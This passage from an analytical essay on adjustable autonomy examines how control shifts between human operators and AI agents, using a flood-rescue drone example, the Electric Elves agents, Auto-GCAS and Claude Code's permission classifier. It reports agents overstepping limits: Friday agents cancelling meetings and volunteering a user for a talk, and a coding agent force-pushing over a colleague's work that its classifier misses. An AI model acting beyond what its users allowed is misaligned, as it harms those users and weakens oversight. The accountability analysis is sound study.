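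Now suppose the relay gets slower, and the planner lowers the score for asking about a real person from 0.8 to 0.5 to reflect the delay. The drone then asks only when the chance that the trace is a person is between about 9% and 47%, so it will now drop its raft without asking on a trace that is 50% likely to be a calf. Whoever enters these scores is setting the agent's authority, and can do so without noticing.

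Choosing a threshold directly does not avoid this because, as Horvitz points out, any threshold implies some set of values. A planner who tells the drone to drop the raft only at 90% has implicitly decided how to weigh missing a person against wasting a raft. LookOut came with default values, and users could change either the values or the thresholds. A designer who ships defaults seems the right person to answer for them, at least until a user who understands the settings replaces them.

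### A rule that predicts whether the human will step in

Horvitz's comparison leaves out the probability that the human supervisor takes over when the agent has control and has not offered to give it up. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, August 2026) adds this probability as an input, called the override propensity, *p*. It stands in for trust, workload and task urgency without modelling any of them.

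The other inputs are costs. At each step, the rule estimates how much more it would cost from then on to leave the agent in control than to have the human in control. Call this difference *D*. Taking over costs the human *h*, mainly in effort and attention, and the agent's part in a handover costs *a*. When the agent has control, there are three possible outcomes:

- The agent keeps control, and nobody pays a switching cost.
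- The human overrides without being offered control. This costs *h* and succeeds with probability *p*, so the expected saving is *pD − h*.
- Both agree to a handover. This costs *h + a* but always succeeds, so the saving is *D − h − a*.

The best choice is the one with the largest saving. With *h* = 0.3, *a* = 0.2 and an attentive human with *p* = 0.7, the agent keeps control while *D* is below 0.43, the human overrides between 0.43 and 0.67, and both agree to a handover above 0.67. An unprompted override is never the best choice if *p* is below *h / (h + a)*, which is 0.6 here. With *p* = 0.3, the agent should keep control until *D* reaches 0.5 and then hand over by agreement. The conditions printed in the paper would start the handover at 0.29, but according to the paper's cost table, a handover between 0.29 and 0.5 produces a net loss. Control passes from the human to the agent only if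 both agree.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, descending to a set altitude. No people took part; a fast, high-cost control program stood in for the human and a slower, lower-cost one for the agent. The researchers set *p* to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 at the end, and gave the rule these values in advance. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the average cost was 40.5, which is 6% lower than with the "human" always in control (43.2) and 11% lower than with the agent always in control (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, which its results do not support.

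A cruder rule, which called in the human whenever the error passed a fixed threshold, did worst at 55.3. The researchers attribute this to needless switching. The result counts against simple thresholds, although they tried only one setting. Each run lasted three seconds and averaged 1.8 switches of control, which would be very demanding for a real operator. The test shows that the calculation can reduce costs when *p* is known, but it gives no evidence that a single number can describe how people behave.

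The override propensity may be more useful for accountability than for control. Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating it from past missions, as the share of occasions on which the human overrode an agent that had not offered control. A planner who has an estimate of 0.3 and still names the operator as the safeguard knows that the safeguard will probably fail. In such a case, the researchers advise alerting the human or making it easier to take over. But the estimate doesn't account for whether an override was needed. A low figure may mean that the agent rarely went wrong. The researchers suggest that a high figure may be a sign of too little trust in the agent, but it may also come from a careful operator with an unreliable drone.

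### Planned sequences and negotiation

The planner can combine several of these rules in a transfer-of-control strategy of the kind Scerri and colleagues formalized. The raft decision might go to the operator, then to a second operator, and then to the drone. The planner fixes this order in advance, and each step is triggered when someone replies or a set time passes. A later section explains how to calculate how long each party should hold the decision.

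A written sequence shows who held the decision at any moment. The planner answers for the order and the timing, and each person answers for their own turn if they knew it had begun.

In negotiation, the human and the agent may both propose actions and object to them, whereas in a sequence, only one party decides at a time. Mercier and colleagues designed a negotiation scheme for a ground robot that looks for fires. They treat disagreements as conflicts over resources, such as when the operator and the autopilot steer the same vehicle in different directions. The scheme sorts conflicts by cause. An operator's order can contradict the agent's plan, the agent's action can override the operator's, the outside world can make either plan unworkable, or the official procedures can be unsuitable. Software then reallocates the resources.

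Most earlier designs did not check the operator's commands. Mercier and colleagues argue that the system should, because operators make mistakes too. In 2008 they had not tried this on a real robot. Their classification would help an inquiry find the cause of a conflict, for instance by tracing unsuitable procedures to the designers or regulators who wrote them, but it does not settle who is accountable.

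Sharing the initiative can help, but it can also cause conflict. When Chiou and colleagues let both the software and the operator switch a simulated robot's mode, navigation improved and the operator's workload fell. With a physical robot, the operator and the software came into conflict over control. Mirsky and colleagues recommend dialogue protocols, which specify what each party may say, what it has committed itself to and when the exchange ends. For the raft, the rule for ending the exchange matters most, because if the drone and the operator still disagree when time runs out, one of them must get the decision. Whoever wrote that rule answers for the choice of who decides. The operator answers for accepting a proposal, unless the agent presented it misleadingly, in which case its developers must account for that.

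### When the agent takes control from the human

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control from a fighter pilot to keep the jet from hitting the ground. When the US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happened when pilots flew working aircraft into the ground, often because they were disoriented or unconscious. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that six earlier warning systems had not changed the accident rate. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and the systems often warned so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

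Engineers and test pilots chose the trigger together. The pilots flew at the ground at many angles and did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. A system that acted earlier would interfere with the mission. Auto-GCAS therefore compares its planned recovery path with a digital terrain map and acts when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. The pilot could not recover unaided in that time. The system shows converging arrows and sounds a warning, then rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control.

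According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, the designers ranked preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This probably helped pilots accept the system, but it also implies that the designers would rather miss an occasional rescue than interrupt pilots who were in no danger. The designers and the Air Force answer for that ranking. Edwards Air Force Base reported changes since 2010 to the system's predictions and altitude buffers, which were meant to protect more aircraft with fewer nuisances.

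Pilots share the accountability too, because they load the terrain map before take-off and can disable the system. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* also mentions a pilot override, and a conscious pilot who can use it is still on the loop. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn and was less than four seconds from death when the jet righted itself. Neither the student nor anyone else could have stopped Auto-GCAS then, so it acted alone. But a pilot who switched the system off beforehand without good reason would have to answer for a crash.

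The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, reports that Auto-GCAS has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014. The flood drone's planner should be careful about copying this kind of automatic takeover. Auto-GCAS is easy to defend because almost every pilot wants to avoid the ground, the manoeuvre lasts seconds, and the pilot then regains control. A drone that took the raft decision from a hesitating operator would be making a choice that is open to dispute and that nobody could reverse.

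### Who answers under each rule

In the table, "inferred" means the attribution follows from the control and knowledge conditions rather than from a source. "Answers" refers to accountability, not blame.

| Rule | What moves control | Who set the trigger | Who could stop the agent | Who knew it might act alone | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed allocation | Nothing during the mission | Planner | Nobody, for decisions given to the agent outright | Planner and authoriser | Planner and authoriser. From a source: Wood, on weapons nobody can recall |
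| Human hands over at will | The operator's choice | Operator, using the controls the designer provided | Operator, while the link works | Operator, if told what the agent may do | Operator for handing over, designer for missing information. Inferred |
| Time-out | The clock | Planner | Operator, until time runs out | Planner, and operator if told what silence means | Planner for the wait and the meaning of silence, operator for a knowing failure to reply. Inferred |
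| Agent asks past a threshold | The agent's estimate of uncertainty or harm | Designer or planner | Operator, for cases the agent refers | Designer and planner | Whoever chose the threshold or vouched for the estimate, operator for referred cases. Inferred |
| Expected value | A comparison of acting, asking and waiting | Whoever assigned the values | Operator, if the agent asks | Whoever assigned the values, if they worked out the effect | Whoever assigned or approved the values. Inferred |
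| Planned sequence | A reply or the clock, at each step | Planner | Whoever holds the decision | Planner, and each holder if alerted | Planner for the order and timing, each alerted holder for their turn. Inferred |
| Negotiation | Agreement, or the rule that ends the exchange | Designer of the protocol | Operator, until the exchange ends | Designer, and operator if told how it ends | Operator for what they accept, designer for the ending. Inferred |
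| Agent takes control | Predicted harm with too little time for the human | For Auto-GCAS, engineers and test pilots | Pilot, if conscious | Engineers, Air Force and pilot | Engineers and Air Force for the trigger, pilot for disabling it. Inferred |

The person who set the trigger is accountable in almost every row, because they had control early enough to use it. The operator's share of the responsibility varies much more, depending on what the operator knew and when.

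### Permission prompts as a transfer rule

Software agents raise the same questions when they ask for permission. In a November 2026 report for the Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems (AAMAS) research community, Mirsky and colleagues recommend governing these agents with models of control transfer. The models should account for uncertainty about what a tool will do, whether the action is reversible, what the agent is permitted to do and whether a human is available. Users should be able to set limits without specifying every action, and an agent should not treat greater autonomy as a reason to override those limits.

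Some of these rules are already in daily use. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documents how the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, handled permissions in November 2026. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. A setting for unattended use blocks every action that would otherwise need approval, which is a fixed allocation of control. Users can switch modes with a keystroke, which is handing over control at will.

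Most interactive sessions default to auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. It blocks actions such as sending sensitive data outside or irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. This resembles a threshold rule, except that a doubtful action normally goes to another model rather than a human. The user gets the decision back only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total.

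Different people set different parts of this rule. Anthropic fixed the limits of three and 20, and users cannot change them. An organisation can configure which code repositories, storage and domains the classifier treats as trusted. Anthropic also lets rules that forbid an action or require a prompt take effect before the classifier evaluates the action. The user chooses the mode or accepts the default.

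Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent force-pushes, overwriting a colleague's work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) uses this wording to illustrate an error by the classifier that decides which actions to block. In such errors, the classifier usually detected the danger but treated a vague remark as consent. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones.

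By the reasoning in the table, Anthropic answers for the classifier, because it chose the balance between missed dangers and needless blocks and knew the results. A user who deliberately chose auto mode for critical shared code also answers, because the documentation warns against using it in place of review on sensitive operations. The case is weaker against a user who simply started the program. Claude Code shows a notice the first time it starts in auto mode by default, but the user may still not understand what the classifier can miss.

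Going back to human approval would not necessarily put the user in control. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands when reviewing prompts, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers might have been more careful with their own projects, but after publishing this figure, Anthropic can hardly treat every click on "yes" as an informed decision. Willison noted on his weblog that auto mode would still let 11% of the harmful actions through.

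Claude Code also has a time-out. If the agent tries to delete a critical location such as the user's home directory, some modes show a prompt with a two-minute countdown. The program refuses the deletion if the user doesn't answer in time, and pressing any key stops the countdown. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind without asking, until the user sends a new message. This rule is sensible for a coding agent, because delaying a deletion rarely hurts anyone, but it would suit the flood drone badly.

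Claude Code therefore covers much of what Mirsky and colleagues ask for, including reversibility, permissions and limits that users set themselves. It handles human availability more crudely. The countdown is two minutes whatever the consequences of waiting, and some runs have no human to hand control back to. In the earlier description of auto mode, an unattended run stopped after too many blocks. By November, the agent instead kept working without the blocked action. Whoever started the run may learn only afterwards that the classifier had repeatedly blocked actions.

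A limit that a user states in conversation can also be lost. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes, but it rereads the conversation each time and does not store the limit as a rule. If the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message, the limit may no longer apply, even though the user believes it does. Anthropic recommends a formal rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. Mirsky and colleagues propose that agents keep a record of responsibilities and outstanding commitments alongside the task, which would address this kind of failure, but they do not test such a record on current agents. They also caution that guarantees proved for a formal model may fail when an agent misreads language or lacks information.

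Other developers require the user to supervise the agent directly on sensitive sites, such as those for banking or email. Feng and colleagues describe this "watch mode" in agents such as OpenAI's Operator and warn that users may watch without paying attention.

### Whether every threshold can have an owner

Because so many people set parts of a rule, each can point to someone else. After the force-push, the user can say that the classifier allowed it, Anthropic can say that the user chose the mode, and the administrator can say that trusting the repository did not mean letting an agent overwrite it. This can happen with only two organisations. Methnani and colleagues report that applicants for the Apple Card, which relied on a credit system from Goldman Sachs, complained that women got lower credit limits than their husbands. Apple's representatives could say only that an algorithm had decided.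 New York's financial regulator did not find unlawful discrimination, but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to appeals.

Methnani and colleagues reply that designers can define everyone's role, including those of developers and policymakers, before the system goes into use. Each threshold and value can then have a named owner. This answers much of the objection, because explicit rules can make responsibility easier to trace. A limit of three blocks or a score of 0.4 for a wasted raft is a definite choice that someone made and can explain, while a human supervisor's hunch about when to step in leaves little to examine afterwards.

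As with "blank check" responsibility, naming an owner does not give that person the knowledge or power to do the job. Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly all checks, and the user must accept responsibility for the agent's actions in a warning dialog before starting it. This is a rare case of a developer stating who is accountable. But the program remembers the acceptance and skips the dialog in later sessions, and an organisation can record acceptance in its own settings, so a user might run the agent unchecked without having seen the warning. Even a user who has read it cannot know which actions they are accepting responsibility for. The dialog identifies someone to ask, but is weak evidence that this person met the knowledge condition.

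Nobody chose the classifier's internal settings one by one, and an override propensity comes from an operator's past behaviour, so the owner of numbers like these has to be whoever approved the method and the test results. That person can explain why the error rate seemed acceptable, though perhaps not why the system made a particular mistake.

Accountability is even harder to assign when an outcome results from several reasonable choices together. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed a separate system to prevent mid-air collisions, and its engineers realised that pulling up to avoid the ground could put a jet in another aircraft's path. Giving each trigger its own owner would not have been enough, so the laboratory began further work to combine the systems and set priorities between them.

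The rescue service needs someone to do the same for the drone. One engineer may be responsible for the estimate that a trace is a person, a second for the figure for relay delay, and the planner for the value of a raft. Each figure may be defensible on its own, but together they let the drone drop the raft without asking at 47% instead of 69%. The authoriser is the obvious person to answer for that result, but only if someone has worked it out and shown it to them before take-off.

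## Setting how long the agent waits before it acts alone

The length of the drone's time-out largely determines how often it will make the raft decision without a human answer. If the planner can estimate how fast the operator answers and how quickly waiting does harm, they can use simple arithmetic to calculate the best time-out and the chance that the drone decides alone. The method came from a research office in California, where software agents using a cruder rule had wrongly cancelled meetings.

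### The Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues gave their research group the Friday agents as part of a system called the Electric Elves, which the group used heavily in the second half of 2000. Friday's hardest decision was judging whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user was usually the better judge, because Friday had only rough information about the user's location and intentions. But a slow answer from the user wasted the other attendees' time, since they might already be in the room.

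The first version learned its rules from the users. When a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions itself in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching sets of if-then rules. One determined the action and the other determined when to hand the decision to the user. After a handover, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer, and when none came, colleagues wasted time in meeting rooms.

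The researchers then added a time-out, so that Friday acted by itself if its user had not responded within five minutes. This helped, but the system still failed badly once it ran around the clock. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose. After another time-out, Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. It also cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Another Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its learned rule correctly, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everybody else.

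Scerri and colleagues concluded that Friday needed to weigh the risk of a wrong decision against the cost of waiting, and to plan more than one step ahead. The fixed five-minute wait also gave users a much better chance to answer in time at their desks than on a handheld device. They took five minutes on average to answer a dialog box at their desks, but an hour to answer a message on a handheld. If answer times followed the pattern the researchers later assumed, Friday would have had to decide alone about 37% of the time when it asked at the desk and 92% when it used the handheld.

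Developers of today's software agents can still choose either of these early rules. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, pauses an agent for human input and "waits indefinitely until you resume execution". Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* describes an agent that can wait hours, days or indefinitely for approval of a risky action, and cancels the action if the request times out. Agno's *Timeout*, a guide to another toolkit, describes a setting where the developer decides whether silence means approving, skipping or cancelling. In the guide's first example, an email draft is approved and sent if nobody responds within five minutes.

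Agno recommends treating silence as approval only when the output is low-risk and delay would cause problems, and as cancellation when a step is critical. This is sensible, but the developer still has to guess how long to wait. The agent may also act later than the chosen limit, because Agno runs no background timer and checks whether time is up only when something resumes the workflow. An agent that must act at 10 minutes would need a separate timer.

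### Calculating the value of a sequence

In 2002 Scerri and colleagues published their replacement for the fixed time-out, the planned transfer-of-control strategy. Their notation uses a letter for whoever holds the decision and a number for how many minutes they hold it. H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide, then passes the decision to the agent. The letter D stands for a postponing action, such as moving a meeting back by 15 minutes. The Elves' two early rules were H and H(5)A. The longer strategy H(5)DH(10)A gives the human five minutes, postpones the meeting, gives the human ten more minutes, and then passes the decision to the agent.

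The model needs four quantities:

- Decision quality, *Q*, is the expected value of a party's decision, allowing for how often it is wrong and how much its mistakes cost.
- Response probability, *p(t)*, describes how likely an answer is at each moment after the handover.
- Wait cost, *W(t)*, is the total loss from leaving the decision unmade until time *t*.
- The postponing action has a price and buys a certain amount of time.

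A decision made at time *t* is worth its quality minus the wait cost so far. The expected value of a strategy, *EU*, is the average of this over all the times at which a decision might come. If *S(T)* is the chance that no answer has come by time *T*, the three simplest strategies are worth:

EU(A) = Q(A) − W(0)

EU(H) = ∫₀^∞ p(t) × [Q(H) − W(t)] dt

EU(HA) = ∫₀^T p(t) × [Q(H) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q(A) − W(T)]

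In the last formula, the integral covers answers that arrive in time, and the final term covers cases where time runs out and the agent decides.

Postponing slows the build-up of wait cost. Suppose the agent postpones at time Δ, paying *k* to gain *v* minutes. A decision at a later time *t* is then worth

Q − W(Δ) − [W(t − v) − W(Δ − v)] − k

The cost up to Δ remains, and after that the cost builds up as it would have done *v* minutes earlier. (The paper's running text reverses two of these signs, but its table of formulas has them right.)

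Horvitz's calculation of when to ask does not account for answers that come late or never. Scerri and colleagues show that when waiting causes harm, how fast the harm grows can change whether the agent should act or ask.

### The flood drone's time-out

Suppose the operator's raft decisions are worth 100 points on average and the drone's are worth 60. The operator's answers take five minutes on average, including both trips through the relay. Answer times follow an exponential distribution, so if no answer has come yet, one is as likely in the next minute as it was in the first. The chance that no answer has come by minute *T* is then e^(−T/5). Each minute of waiting subtracts 4 points for the first ten minutes, while a person in the water can still hold on, and 20 points after that. These figures are invented, and a real planner would have to estimate them from exercises and earlier flights.

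If the drone acts at once, it scores 60. If it waits indefinitely, it spends an average of 4.32 minutes waiting at the lower penalty rate and 0.68 minutes at the higher one. It therefore loses an average of 17.3 + 13.5 = 30.8 points, for an expected score of 69.2.

Suppose the drone asks the operator to decide and acts alone if it has no answer by minute 10. The operator then decides in 86.5% of cases and the drone in 13.5%. The average decision is worth 94.6 points, and the average wait subtracts 17.3, which leaves 77.3.

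Ten minutes is the best time-out for this sequence. To see why, compare acting now with waiting a moment longer. If *r* is the rate at which answers arrive and *w* is the cost of waiting per minute, a short wait *dt* brings an answer with probability *r dt*. The answer improves the decision by Q(H) − Q(A), while the wait costs *w dt*. The drone should therefore keep waiting as long as

r × [Q(H) − Q(A)] > w

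Here *r* is 0.2 per minute and the quality gap is 40, so waiting gains 8 points a minute. That is more than the 4 points a minute lost to delay before minute 10, but less than the 20 lost afterwards. The rule uses only the current rates, so it can mislead if delay will later lose fewer points or an answer will become more likely. For example, it may be worth waiting for an operator who comes back on duty at minute 12.

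Suppose the drone also carries a small buoy that a person can cling to. Dropping it at minute 10 subtracts 3 points and delays the steep phase by five minutes, so the drone can wait until minute 15. If no answer comes by then, it has lost 63 points: 40 up to minute 10, 20 over the next five minutes, and 3 for the buoy. Waiting that long without the buoy would have lost 140. The expected score rises to 78.6.

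| Strategy | Expected score | Chance that the drone decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| A: act at once | 60.0 | 100% |
| H: wait indefinitely | 69.2 | 0% |
| H(10)A: ask, then act at minute 10 | 77.3 | 13.5% |
| H(10)DH(5)A: ask, drop the buoy at minute 10, act at minute 15 | 78.6 | 5.0% |

### When to take a decision back and when to buy time

Scerri and colleagues prove three general results, or lemmas, about such strategies. The first is that the agent should eventually take a decision back if, at some moment, the expected loss from leaving it with the human from then on exceeds the difference in quality between the human's decision and its own. At minute 10, without a buoy, the drone can expect to wait another five minutes and lose 20 points a minute. That loss of 100 points exceeds the 40-point difference in quality, so the drone should take the decision back.

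If the drone always lost 4 points for each minute it waited, its expected future loss would be 20 points at every moment, and it should never take the decision back. This holds even after an hour of silence, as long as the operator is still as likely as ever to answer, because the drone cannot recover the points it has already lost.

The comparison also depends on how the planner treats the worst cases. Scerri and colleagues assume a deadline after which the loss stops growing. If the drone's loss were capped at 100 points, which it reaches at minute 13, waiting indefinitely would score 76.6, almost as much as asking and then acting at minute 10. The scores would be close because most of the advantage of taking the decision back came from avoiding a few very long waits.

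Under the second lemma, postponement is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected wait cost by more than the postponement itself costs. Dropping the buoy at minute 10 gives the drone five more minutes at the lower wait cost. Those minutes are worth 12.6 points, so the drone should drop the buoy if doing so costs less than that. In the paper's worked example, postponing helps most when the chance of an answer is neither very high nor very low, because extra time makes little difference if the operator is about to answer anyway or has gone home.

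The third lemma shows that for any number of postponements, there is some situation in which exactly that many is best, so no single number is best in every situation. If the drone had a stock of identical buoys at 3 points each, it should drop another every five minutes until it ran out, because it would face the same choice each time. In an office, each delay annoys people more than the one before, so the best number is usually small. Together, the lemmas imply that no strategy is best for every decision, and that a longer sequence may be no better than a single handover.

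### How the new rule worked in the office

The best strategy for a meeting changed as its users moved around, so the researchers used a Markov decision process to update the choice. This describes a problem as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and the reward. For a meeting, the state included who held the decision, whether they had answered, the time and the user's location. Friday could ask, wait, postpone the meeting, or announce whether its user would attend. A standard algorithm then found the best action for each of 2,800 states. The researchers gave any fourth postponement an infinite penalty, so the 50 delays could not happen again. Users could also add constraints, such as a ban on moving meetings to lunchtime.

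Ten users worked with the system between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings moved or did not take place, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes by itself. After the switch to the new method, the agents never repeated the earlier disasters. Their remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a user a few minutes too early.

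This is encouraging, but the users belonged to the researchers' own group, and nobody ran the old and new versions side by side. The users also adapted to the agents. Some came to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) draws lessons from the project about adjustable autonomy and about privacy and social norms in offices.

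Scerri and colleagues also used the formulas to calculate what simple strategies were worth for two kinds of meeting, and compared these values with the sequences that the Markov decision process chose:

| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA | Sequence chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active user, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small meeting, active user, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
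| Small meeting, active user, at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large meeting, passive user, in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large meeting, passive user, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
| Large meeting, passive user, at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

The enormous losses from waiting indefinitely come from the assumption that wait costs grow exponentially, not from any measured harm. The other columns are more useful. Asking before deciding was worth much more than deciding at once, except with a passive user who was away from the department, where asking gained nothing. Postponing after asking helped slightly in one case and made things worse in the others.

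The researchers report that, leaving aside postponements at the start, the chosen sequences matched the model's predictions except for a slight discrepancy in the first row. That is a large qualification, since four of the six sequences start with two postponements. The simple model assumes that users stay where they are, whereas Friday could postpone a meeting to find out more before asking.

For another task, choosing who would present at the research meeting, conditions hardly varied from week to week. The researchers found that three lines of code for HA could replace the Markov decision process. In the three cases they compared, both versions stopped taking bids at similar times. A planner who faces the same decision under steady conditions may therefore need only one well-chosen time-out.

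To see whether meetings were a special case, the researchers generated random groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers with different speeds and abilities. In 70% of these groups, the best strategy contained more than one transfer of control. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the most capable party and wait. When it grew fast, the agent did best to give that party a brief chance to decide and then take the decision back.

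The 70% figure suggests that planned sequences are useful beyond the office, but it isn't an estimate of how many real missions need them. Every random group included an agent that could answer instantly, and wait costs always rose exponentially, two assumptions that favour taking a decision back.

### The chance of acting alone as a planning figure

The authoriser can know before take-off that the operator will fail to answer about one in seven raft questions (13.5%) within ten minutes. Scerri and colleagues calculate expected value and do not treat this probability as something a person should approve, but it follows directly from their response probabilities. It also bears on the knowledge condition for responsibility. An authoriser who has seen the figure cannot later claim that nobody expected the drone to act alone, although the particular harm may still have been hard to foresee.

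The figure can also change which plan looks best. The buoy reduces the chance that the drone decides alone from 13.5% to 5.0%, but it adds only 1.3 points to the expected score, so a planner who looked only at scores might leave it behind to save weight.

An authoriser who thinks a 5.0% chance of the drone deciding alone is too high can ask for a lower one. Without the buoy, the drone would have to wait 23 minutes to bring the chance down to 1%, and the expected score would fall to 69.8. A second operator would help far more. If the drone asks both operators at once, they answer independently at the same average speed, and the first answer stands, the drone decides alone 1.8% of the time and the score rises to 89.5. Scerri and colleagues left such parallel requests out of their model.

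The percentage applies to a single question. If the drone asks five separate questions on a flight, with a ten-minute limit on each and no buoys, the chance that at least one goes unanswered is about 52%. An authoriser should therefore also see the figure for the whole flight. Both figures count a question as unanswered if the operator has replied but the answer is still in the relay when time runs out. Mirsky and colleagues similarly note that software agents must allow for slow responses and for actions already under way when an answer arrives.

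The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the chance of an answer stays constant. Scerri and colleagues considered this a reasonable approximation for people moving around an office, but a radio link may be dead. Suppose the link has a 10% chance of being dead at the start, and the operator otherwise answers as before. The chance that the drone decides alone at minute 10 rises from 13.5% to 22%. If no answer has come by then, there is a 45% chance that the link is dead, so waiting gains 4.4 points a minute instead of 8. Even at the lower wait cost of 4 points a minute, a longer wait is hardly worthwhile, and the drone should save its buoy. If the drone could test the link, it would know whether to wait.

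### When many agents ask at once

Scerri and colleagues modelled each decision in isolation, but warned that handing many decisions to one person makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes such delays during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation before going on. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but made so many requests that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

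The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and the disruption delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Neither account separates taxis that were waiting for an answer from those that had stopped for other reasons. At a city hearing the following March, Waymo confirmed that a surge in requests had slowed its responses, but it declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles. Without that ratio, outsiders can't estimate how long a vehicle would wait in the next emergency.

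The power cut raised so many questions at once that it also slowed the answers. A flood could do the same to a rescue service. If several drones find heat traces in the same hour, the average answer might take 15 minutes instead of five. Under H(10)A, each drone would then decide alone 51% of the time, and the expected score would be 50.3, less than the 60 for acting at once. When answers take ten minutes on average, the expected gain from waiting equals the 4 points it loses each minute. If answers are any slower, the drone shouldn't ask at all. Scerri and colleagues found a similarly abrupt change when they varied users' response times. Friday kept asking until the expected delay reached a certain length, and then asked far less.

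Waymo says it is giving its vehicles more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the model's terms, this narrows the quality gap and makes waiting less worthwhile. The alternative is to treat human attention as a shared resource. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that can pass questions to human experts. Its system passes on a question when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the total loss from asking, which includes the expert's time and the delay it causes for everything else in the queue.

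The length of the queue can greatly affect whether the system should ask the experts. Suppose each waiting question adds a 1-point penalty per round, and the experts have a 50% chance of clearing one question each round. By the paper's formula, a question that joins an empty queue adds 2 points, but one that joins a queue of four adds 10, even if no more questions arrive. The system might therefore ask about a doubtful answer when the experts are free and let the same answer through when they are busy. In a test on medical questions, accounting for the queue did not help when experts cleared each question before the next arrived, but was essential when they fell behind.

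Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right and that the system cannot take a question back, so their rule determines whether to ask but not how long to wait. They also point out that the system learns whether the model was right only from the questions it passes to the experts. Likewise, if the drone stops asking because the operator is busy, the rescue service loses evidence about whether the drone's own decisions are good enough.

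Planned sequences can also help when one person serves many agents. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, used them with a large number of drones and a few humans. A mobile software agent carried each decision around the group until it got human input or made the decision itself. The paper gives only initial results, but the system is designed to allow for slow human responses.

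### What the expected score leaves out

The scores for decision quality measure outcomes and add nothing for having a human decide. Suppose a software update raises the drone's decision quality from 60 to 85, only 15 points below the operator's. Each minute of waiting then gains 3 points but loses 4, so the best strategy is never to ask. The drone would go from deciding 13.5% of raft questions alone to deciding all of them, even though the operator would still make better decisions.

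Someone who thinks that a human should decide who gets the only raft can add a bonus for human decisions. To keep the original drone waiting past minute 10 without a buoy, the bonus would have to exceed 60 points, which is as much as a whole decision by the drone is worth. The gain from waiting exceeds 20 points a minute only if the bonus is that large. Others will object to assigning points to human judgement and forbid the drone to drop the raft unapproved. They can still use the calculation to see that the ban loses 8.1 points for each question, the difference between waiting indefinitely and acting at minute 10.

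The score also treats each raft decision in isolation. While the drone hovers over one trace, it isn't searching for others, and a raft dropped now won't be available for the next person. The planner can include both effects in the wait cost and the decision quality, but has to estimate them for people not yet found. Giving the operator 100 points also assumes a good answer, which a tired person with a blurred picture may not give.

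Finally, the answer rate may depend on the time-out itself. An operator who knows that the drone will decide at minute 10 can avoid a terrible choice by saying nothing. If some operators do this, a planner who uses answer times from flights with no time-out will underestimate the chance that the drone decides alone. The planner should instead measure answer times in exercises with a time-out, where the operator knows what will happen when it expires.

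## Testing whether the human can use the control they keep

The ten-minute time-out calculated for the flood drone helps only if the operator can use those ten minutes. A right to decide is of little use to someone who lacks the time to think, the information to judge the case, the skill to interpret it, or a working control.

Any one of these can fail even when the others work. If each trip through the relay takes a minute, the operator has eight minutes rather than ten, because the picture arrives at minute 1 and the answer must leave by minute 9. If the screen shows the heat trace but not the rising water around it, the operator may take all eight to make a decision that needed two. An operator who has practised only on clear images may mistake a calf for a person. Even if the operator answers "no", the answer may still be in the relay when the raft falls.

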